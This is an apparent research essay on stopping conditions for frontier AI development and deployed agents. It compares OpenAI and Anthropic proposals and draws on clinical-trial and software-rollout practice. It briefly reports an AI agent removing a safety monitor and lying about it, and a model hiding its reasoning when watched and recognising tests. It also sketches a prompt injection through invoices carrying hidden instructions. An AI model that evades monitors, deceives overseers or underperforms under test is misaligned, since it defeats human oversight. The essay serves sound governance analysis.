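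Another weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki replies that improvements in it lead to new abilities. But he doesn't know which abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and he concedes that nobody could have predicted what appeared at earlier scores. A health officer can roughly estimate from a lake's bacteria count how many swimmers may fall ill, but a perplexity score gives no such estimate of harm. A limit on perplexity could therefore give researchers time to study a new model, but it could not show when models become dangerous.

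The third weakness is the most serious for agents, because reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, and the reinforcement learning that produces agents comes after pretraining. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same scores, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI released Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas in between. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed all three.

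Finally, nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. The minimum is above zero because some text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced perplexity limits would then allow a larger jump in intelligence at each step. Pachocki meant developers to combine perplexity with other measurements, which could deal with some of these problems, but he did not say which measurements.

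### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal on 30 November. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

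Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the post at length, including a concession that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but its quotations also give no numerical limit and name no enforcer. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot.

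A limit "relative to people" also needs a human score, which Pachocki's essay doesn't give. The comparisons people care about, such as whether a person can follow and correct what an AI system is doing, may have little to do with predicting code.

The post is clearer about what developers must show. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing wrong. OpenAI said models have become harder to monitor as they became more capable.

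If OpenAI takes that criterion seriously, the first limit may need to be set close to the capabilities of the models it already sells. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to the same account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it (The Vanguard USA, 2026). This evidence doesn't show that Astra should be off the market, since OpenAI has other safeguards. But the monitorability criterion has no pass mark, so it's unclear whether Astra would meet it.

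Three years earlier, OpenAI had a clearer idea of who would enforce limits. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. It also thought the world would eventually need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deployed them. That plan didn't include a way to measure capability growth. The 2026 plan does, but it names nobody to check the measurement. OpenAI still supports outside enforcement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on its behalf for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities.

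### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His second essay, on 30 November, has five principles for legislation. Common Dreams (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describe them as follows:

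1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. A powerful new model has to wait before it can help develop more advanced successors.
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

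The waiting period is the most detailed proposal. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people.

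Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes his comparison of the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. The comparison fits because the wait would matter little now and much more later. Suppose a new model takes 120 days to help build its successor. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days. If AI then cuts the building time to 10 days, the wait keeps the cycle at 100 days or more, so a company can complete at most three cycles in a year.

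Those figures are invented, and they overstate the delay, because older models could go on helping in the meantime. The wait also limits only how often a new model appears, so each one could still be far stronger than the last. The trigger is vague too, and a company that made many small upgrades could claim that none of the new models had significantly higher capabilities.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a 10-day building time, a 14-day wait would still allow 15 cycles a year, so it is a very weak limit. But it may show whether a company can follow such a rule and what it loses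 by doing so.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It plans to use the time to protect their weights and improve their alignment. Constantin reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

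No rule required Anthropic to make this sacrifice, and the decision counts in its favour. Outsiders know roughly when Anthropic will review the delay, but not what progress would satisfy it. Anthropic also wasn't responding to a specific observation that could prompt the same decision if it recurred. thezvi adds that, in the prospectus for its November share sale, Anthropic says Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." Lawyers may have insisted on that wording, but Anthropic is still telling investors not to treat the essays as a schedule.

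Anthropic took one step that did affect customers when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers for detecting misuse. This delayed some launches, but people can still use existing agents because the pause applies to new models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their policy as moderating the pace, not stopping.

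### The draft bill

A draft bill from Anthropic defines how much harm is too much, which Amodei's essays do not. Politico published the confidential text in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

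These thresholds, which mirror California's AI laws, are far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They are much closer to what an ordinary agent could do. The imagined $200 million theft through the agent that pays invoices would reach a fifth of the bill's $1 billion threshold, and would exceed it with slightly more than 50,000 firms instead of 10,000.

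The government would still find it hard to act. Only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. It is easiest to prove that a loss is imminent after the money has started to disappear. The draft also let companies pay the evaluators who assessed them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would, however, have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

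Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that Anthropic's version had no standards or licences for evaluators and would make it much harder to block a dangerous model. Anthropic conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

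The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company had proposed giving a government agency the power to block models that posed unacceptable risk or pull them from use, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By the end of November Amodei was again asking for government power to block unsafe models. He also said that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

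Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the November essay but doubted that Anthropic would support it in practice, because the October draft is the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation, but said it could easily prove him wrong by backing a bill that contained Amodei's principles, which is a fair test.

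### Bans and regulatory capture

Some critics think a speed limit is the wrong remedy. In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared the situation to speeding towards a cliff, where a driver has to brake and not merely slow down. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

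Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objected more narrowly that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating. The arithmetic supports him on the waiting periods. Amodei's fifth principle could in theory do more, but only if someone set the safety thresholds high enough to stop a company.

A pause until things are "much better" has the same defect as many of the developers' statements, because no one could check whether the condition for restarting had been met. A ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities also needs a test for whether a model surpasses them. But supporters of a ban can at least answer that the harm from a misjudgment under their policy is delay.

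Other critics fear regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, responded to the essay by arguing that the largest developers can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out. Common Dreams quotes a different version of this concern from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

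Le Pogam's worry is a reason for regulators to write the thresholds themselves. Westover and Sheffield's worry is harder to answer. It applies to any rule that relies on predicting danger, but less to failure triggers, because investigators can count escapes and stolen payments without predicting anything.

A third group expects the limits to restrict too much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But it warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies that treat all use of AI to improve AI as harmful and ban progress in fields such as medicine. The safety research that Anthropic exempts is also hard to separate from the work the limits would restrict, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful.

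### What would change for agents already in use?

The table shows how the proposals score on the six parts of a stopping condition, with an added column for agents that customers already have. As before, a rule that blocks progress until someone meets a condition gets partial credit for time.

| Proposal | What to measure | Value | Who decides | Action | Time allowed | Restart criterion | Limits agents in use? |
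|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September: safety cases for training | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Pachocki: common limits on perplexity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Altman and Brockman: limits relative to people | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Amodei: 60 to 90 day wait | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | For one use |
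| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | For one use |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Above $1 billion or 50 people |

The two waits get partial credit for a restart criterion because they end on a known date, but that date doesn't depend on what anyone has learned by then. The draft bill scores well because it uses definite terms, which courts need. Its remaining faults are that the threshold is too high and that it is hard to prove the threshold applies.

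None of the other rules depends on what an agent can reach. A model's perplexity is the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, and whether or not it can spend their money. 80,000 Hours presents this as reassuring, since companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. But it is also a problem for the low-stakes argument, because the harm from today's agents can grow without any new model.

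Limits on training would help indirectly. If they slowed the arrival of stronger models, developers would have more time to apply the lessons from one model before releasing the next, as the argument for early release requires. Catastrophic risks may also deserve attention first. OpenAI's stage reviews do consider access as well as ability, and Amodei's position on lawsuits would let a robbed customer seek compensation afterwards.

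The waiting periods come closest to a limit on permissions, since they forbid a particular use of a model for a fixed time, whatever its abilities. Amodei applied the idea only to AI research. A company that accepted all of these proposals could still release the invoice-paying agent to another 10,000 firms next week and raise the amount the agent may pay without approval.

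## How could the argument be made conditional and checkable?

Doctors who test new cancer drugs also learn by exposing people to risk, and they write down beforehand what will make them stop. In the first trials of a drug, they usually treat patients whose other therapies have failed. They start with a low dose and look for the highest dose people can safely take.

### Three patients at a time

Most of these trials have followed a rule called the 3+3 design. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) cites a survey that found it in 96.7% of first-stage cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008. Doctors give three patients the same dose and watch for serious reactions. If nobody has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one patient does, three more get the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of the new three reacts. If two or more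 patients react, the trial stops.

Anyone can work out how often this rule will go wrong before a single patient takes the drug. Suppose each patient has a probability *p* of a serious reaction. The chance that none of the first three reacts is (1 − *p*)³. The chance that exactly one reacts is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and the next three must then all be fine, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)³. Multiplying those two gives 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵, so:

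chance of raising the dose = (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

| True reaction rate | None of 3 reacts | One of 3, then none of 3 | Chance of raising the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.177 | 91% |
| 30% | 0.343 | 0.151 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.047 | 17% |

Even if a dose harms half the people who take it, doctors have about a one in six chance of raising the dose further. This risk is uncomfortable, but they know it at the start and can choose a stricter rule. OpenAI planned to widen access to Operator once the company was "confident", so nobody could have calculated a comparable figure for its plan.

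The definition of a serious reaction also has to be in writing. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017) gave thyroid cancer patients pazopanib together with radioactive iodine. Their protocol counted any side effect that delayed treatment by more than 14 days as serious. One patient in the first group developed severe fatigue and an irregular heartbeat, which delayed treatment that long, so the doctors had to expand the group to six. Without the written rule, they might have discounted the episode, because cardiologists didn't think the patient was in danger of a cardiac event. The larger group had further serious side effects affecting the blood, recruitment was slow, and the researchers dropped the combination.

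The 3+3 design has serious faults, and Jaki and colleagues advise against it. One reaction among three patients is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%. In a comparison they cite, 35% of patients received the best dose under the 3+3 design, against 55% under designs that re-estimate the risk from all the data so far. Jaki and colleagues suspect that the 3+3 design is still used only because it is easy to explain. Being easy to explain probably matters more for a company's public promise than in a hospital, because customers and journalists need to be able to check the promise without a statistician.

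The rule also permits a lot of harm. According to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, it is designed to find a dose at which about one patient in five has a serious reaction. Patients with few other options may accept that risk, but no firm would accept an agent that mishandled one invoice in five. A developer could use a rule of the same form with a much lower limit on errors, but would need a far larger sample.

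### Who looks at the results

Larger trials of a new treatment can last for years, and the company running one often hands the accumulating results to a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a non-binding draft from the US drug regulator, recommends that members have no significant financial ties to the company apart from their fee, and that they agree on a written charter before anyone analyses the early results.

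The company still makes the final decision. But the FDA recommends that companies tell it about every safety recommendation a committee makes, so it would be hard to overrule a committee without the FDA knowing.

A committee that checks the results repeatedly will sometimes see a difference that is due to chance. If it looks five times at regular intervals and applies the usual 5% standard each time, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set stricter limits for early looks. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial of a thrush treatment meant to prevent premature births, with a single look planned halfway through. The researchers would treat a result at that point as significant only if chance alone would produce it about 0.3% of the time or less. At the end, the standard was 4.97%, almost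 the usual one.

The FDA says that stopping a trial for harm should usually require less proof than stopping it because the treatment works. Some researchers don't follow that advice. The protocol for a trial of defibrillation methods, *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, required evidence of harm that chance would produce in fewer than one in 2,000 trials. Others combine a rule with discretion. In a UK trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after vein treatment, the committee can stop the trial for safety at any time without a statistical test (*Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*).

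A committee can also respond in steps. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, enrolled 16,608 women in a trial of combined hormone treatment after menopause. In 2000 and 2001, its monitoring board recommended telling participants that the treatment was no longer likely to protect them against heart disease, as had been hoped, but the trial continued. It stopped in July 2002, years early, because breast cancer risk had exceeded a preset limit and the overall risks outweighed the benefits (*Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*).

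Some events are bad enough that a single one should trigger a stop, without any estimate of how often they happen. After a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes in 2016, France required researchers to suspend dosing if any volunteer in a first-in-human trial went to hospital, according to Fierce Biotech's *EMA updates first human trial guidance to tighten volunteer safety*. The authorities would then re-inspect every clinic running that type of study.

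### Releases that undo themselves

Software companies face a problem closer to an AI developer's, because they change products that people are already using. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, described its method in comments to a US standards agency. A new version typically begins by handling at most 10% of the requests in one place. The release system waits at least an hour before going further, and at least 12 hours after the first region has the new version. It can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that a period with too little use to test the new version doesn't count as a success.

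If errors or delays exceed a set level, the system restores the previous version automatically, often before the engineer on call has begun to investigate. Urgent fixes can move faster, but they need extra scrutiny from senior engineers and still go through every stage. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists releasing again without waiting, and abandoning the plan in order to meet a faster timetable, among the common mistakes.

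### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer may replace the model halfway through a rollout, whereas a drug stays the same from the first patient to the last. One model's clean record therefore shouldn't automatically count for its successor.

Attackers adapt to an agent's defences, unlike side effects in a clinical trial, and they often succeed after many attempts even when the first one fails. Testers therefore have to attack the agent persistently, using methods that are new to it.

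One patient's reaction doesn't usually make another's more likely. Agents tend to fail together, because every copy has the same flaws and a forged invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. An audit of many sessions from a few customers therefore provides less information than the number suggests. Statisticians correct for this with a formula:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

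Here *n* is the number of sessions, *m* is the number from each customer, and *ρ* measures how alike one customer's sessions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose auditors check 100 sessions from each of 30 customers and *ρ* is 0.05. Those 3,000 sessions give as much information as about 500 independent ones. If the auditors find no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent sessions. If they instead check six sessions from each of 500 customers, the 3,000 sessions are equivalent to 2,400 independent ones. This correction doesn't account for a flaw that affects every customer at once.

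A developer can't estimate the rate of rare disasters by waiting for them, because it would find out its estimate was wrong when a disaster happened. The developer has to limit the damage a failure can do, and test separately whether the agent can get past that limit.

Rolling back an agent also repairs less than rolling back a website, because restoring the old version doesn't recover money or emails the agent has already sent. And unlike patients in a trial, a supplier whose payment the agent sends to a thief never agreed to take part.

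### A model condition

AI companies are familiar with stopping conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of 12 safety frameworks, before the 2026 rewrites. These frameworks mostly address catastrophes, so this section uses an ordinary product as its example.

Suppose the agent that pays invoices for 10,000 small firms asks a person before each payment, and its developer wants it to pay without asking. The developer first tries this for one quarter with 500 firms that volunteer. Their banks limit the agent to $500 per payment and $1,000 per firm per day, so criminals could steal at most $500,000 a day across all the firms. Each firm receives about 20 invoices a week, so the agent would make about 130,000 payments in the quarter.

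An action counts as unauthorised if the agent pays money the firm doesn't owe or enters a system the firm hasn't given it access to, no matter who was at fault. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | The condition |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Whether the model can get past its payment limit when testers order it to try; unauthorised actions in a random audit of 3,000 payments; failures that firms, banks or monitors report |
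| Value that triggers action | Capability ceiling: one success in 100 attempts. Minor failure: one unauthorised action in the audit. Serious failure: two in the audit, one cause affecting more than five firms, or any payment above the limit |
| Who decides | An outside panel of three on a fixed fee, with no shares in the developer or its rivals |
| Action | Minor failure: no new firms. Serious failure or ceiling: every firm goes back to approving each payment |
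| Time allowed | One working day for a minor failure, one hour for a serious failure or the ceiling |
| Restart criterion | After a minor failure, 3,000 more clean payments. After a serious one, a repair that survives 300 replayed attacks, then 3,000 clean payments with approval switched on. After the ceiling, a safety case. The panel must agree each time |

The permission also expires after 12 months or when the developer changes the model, whichever comes first, and the agent then goes back to asking for approval. The developer therefore has to produce evidence to keep the permission, which without an expiry date would continue for as long as nobody objected.

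The panel has more power than a drug trial's committee, which only advises. The developer may stop the agent at any time, but only the panel can widen access or restart it. A drug company that ignores its committee still needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug. The developer of an invoicing agent usually needs no such approval, so a panel it could ignore would offer less protection.

The ceiling is there because the payment limit keeps the stakes low. An agent that can defeat the limit could cause much larger losses, even if it has behaved well so far. To find out whether it can, testers have to tell it to try, and they should use a version without its usual refusals. Even then, a model may hold back if it recognises a test. METR found commitments to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven of the 12 frameworks.

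The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The same precaution is sensible for this agent, because a company that has passed its last threshold has none left for detecting further increases in risk.

The audit has the same structure as the 3+3 design. If 3,000 payments include no unauthorised action, the true rate, *p*, is probably below about 0.1%, and the agent can go to 2,500 firms. If they include exactly one, auditors check another 3,000, and access widens only if those include none. If payments are independent, the chance of widening access is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ + 3,000*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁹⁹⁹.

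| True rate of unauthorised actions | Chance of widening access |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 500 | Under 1% |

The developer could publish this table before the pilot begins. A firm that thinks 6% is too high could then ask for a larger audit.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean up to 130 wrong payments in the pilot, costing at most $65,000. At 10,000 firms, the same rate would mean 2,600 wrong payments and up to $1.3 million in losses. To keep the total loss at the pilot's level, the developer would need a rate 20 times lower and an audit of about 60,000 payments. The developer would have to enlarge the audit as access grows or say openly that it accepts a larger total loss.

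### Three possible quarters

If, during the quarter, the audit finds nothing, the model fails all 100 attempts to get past its limit, and nobody reports a serious failure, the panel allows the agent's release to 2,500 firms. The developer still can't claim that the agent makes no mistakes, or raise the payment limit without a separate trial.

In a quarter with a minor failure, the auditors find that the agent paid a $340 invoice twice. The supplier returns the money. The 500 firms keep the agent, but no others get it. The developer can leave the agent unchanged while auditors check another 3,000 payments. If those are clean, one failure in 6,000 puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.08%. Or the developer can fix the fault, but then the count starts again because the audited payments were made by a different version of the agent. Without that rule, a developer could fix each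 fault as it appeared and still count all the clean payments made before the fix.

In a serious failure, a criminal might take over a stationery supplier's email account in the fifth week and send out invoices with hidden instructions. The agent pays $500 at each of 40 firms before a bookkeeper notices. The developer could easily afford the $20,000 loss, but a single cause has affected more than five firms, so the developer puts all 500 firms back on approval within an hour of learning this. A random audit of 3,000 payments at the end of the quarter would have had about a 40% chance of missing all 40 fraudulent payments, so the condition can't rely on the audit alone.

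The developer then repairs the agent, and testers attack it with 300 new versions of the same trick. If none works, the success rate for that kind of attack is probably below 1%. Next, people at the firms approve each payment while auditors check 3,000 of the agent's proposals. A wrong proposal counts as a failure even if a person catches it before any money is lost. If the agent passes, the panel can let it make payments unattended again at the 500 firms.

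Suppose instead that the agent has a perfect record, but its next model gets past the payment limit in four of 100 attempts. The permission ends even though nobody has lost any money, because the low-stakes phase is over for this product. The developer now needs to show that its safeguards can contain a model that can defeat its limits.

### The argument rewritten

With these conditions included, the case for releasing the agent becomes:

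*For the next 12 months, it is reasonable to let this agent pay invoices unattended, starting with 500 firms, because its mistakes cost little while it can pay no more than $500 at a time and cannot get past that limit. Real use will reveal failures that tests missed, and outside auditors will count them. Access may widen after 3,000 clean payments. It must stop widening after one unauthorised action, and every firm must go back to approving payments after a second, after a failure that spreads to more than five firms, or after any breach of the limit. Lessons from this model do not count as proof about the next one. If a model becomes able to get past the limit, the claim that its mistakes cost little is no longer true, and this argument no longer supports letting it act unattended.*

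This version supports much less than the original. It doesn't justify giving the agent to all 10,000 firms at once, and it gives no reason to release an agent that can read a lawyer's email. But evidence can count against it. If the second audit finds another unauthorised payment, the developer can still say it has learned something, but it can't use the lesson as a reason to sign up more firms.

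### What outsiders would need to see

The developer would have to publish the condition, with a date on it, before the pilot started. Medicine already has standards for this. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should set out their stopping guidelines in the trial's protocol, including who will see early results and who makes the final decision to stop. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, they should explain those guidelines again when they report the trial. A reader can then compare the protocol and the report for changes.

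The wording also has to leave little room for interpretation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a UK government recommendation that different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. The panel could test the wording by giving two auditors the same 200 payment records. If they often disagree about which payments were unauthorised, the definition needs revising before anyone relies on it.

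Auditors would need the complete record, including the model version that handled each payment, and they would have to draw the sample themselves. They could check the number of payments in the record against the banks' figures. If the banks count 130,000 payments and the developer's log has 129,000, someone has to explain the missing 1,000. Firms also need a way to report failures directly to the panel, because the developer has an interest in treating a bad payment as the customer's mistake.

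A promise to stop within an hour is worth little if the switch fails, as OpenAI's automatic cut-off did in September 2026. To test this, the developer could hold a quarterly drill, putting all 500 firms back on approval while the panel times it.

The public would need to see the number of firms and payments, the number audited, the failures, the result of the ceiling test, and the panel's decision, but not anyone's invoices.

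### What the scheme would cost

If an auditor takes ten minutes per payment, 3,000 payments take 500 hours. At $80 an hour, that is $40,000 a quarter, or $80 for each firm in the pilot. Auditing 60,000 payments for 10,000 firms would cost $800,000, still $80 per firm. This is expensive compared with the loss being measured, which is at most $130 per firm at a failure rate of 0.1%. The developer could reasonably audit less after several clean quarters, much as AWS waits less in the later stages of a release. It would have to write that reduction into the condition too, or it would be tempted to cut the audit just when the results got worse.

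Good agents would sometimes not pass. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has about a 9% chance of not passing in any given quarter, so it has about a 25% chance of at least one delay over three quarters. A needless return to approvals would also waste time. If each approval takes a minute, the 500 firms would spend nearly 2,200 hours a quarter on them. Some people would start clicking "approve" without reading, which would remove much of the protection.

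Auditors would have to read private business records, so firms would need to agree to that before joining. A small developer might struggle to pay for the panel and the testers, although sharing a panel among several companies would reduce the cost.

The developer would also lose time. If it must spend three months with 500 firms and another three with 2,500, it can't reach all 10,000 in less than six months, while a rival could switch on unattended payments for all of its customers immediately. The developer would recover some of that loss if firms or their insurers would pay more for an agent with an audited record. Otherwise, it would probably adopt the scheme only if the law required its rivals to do the same.
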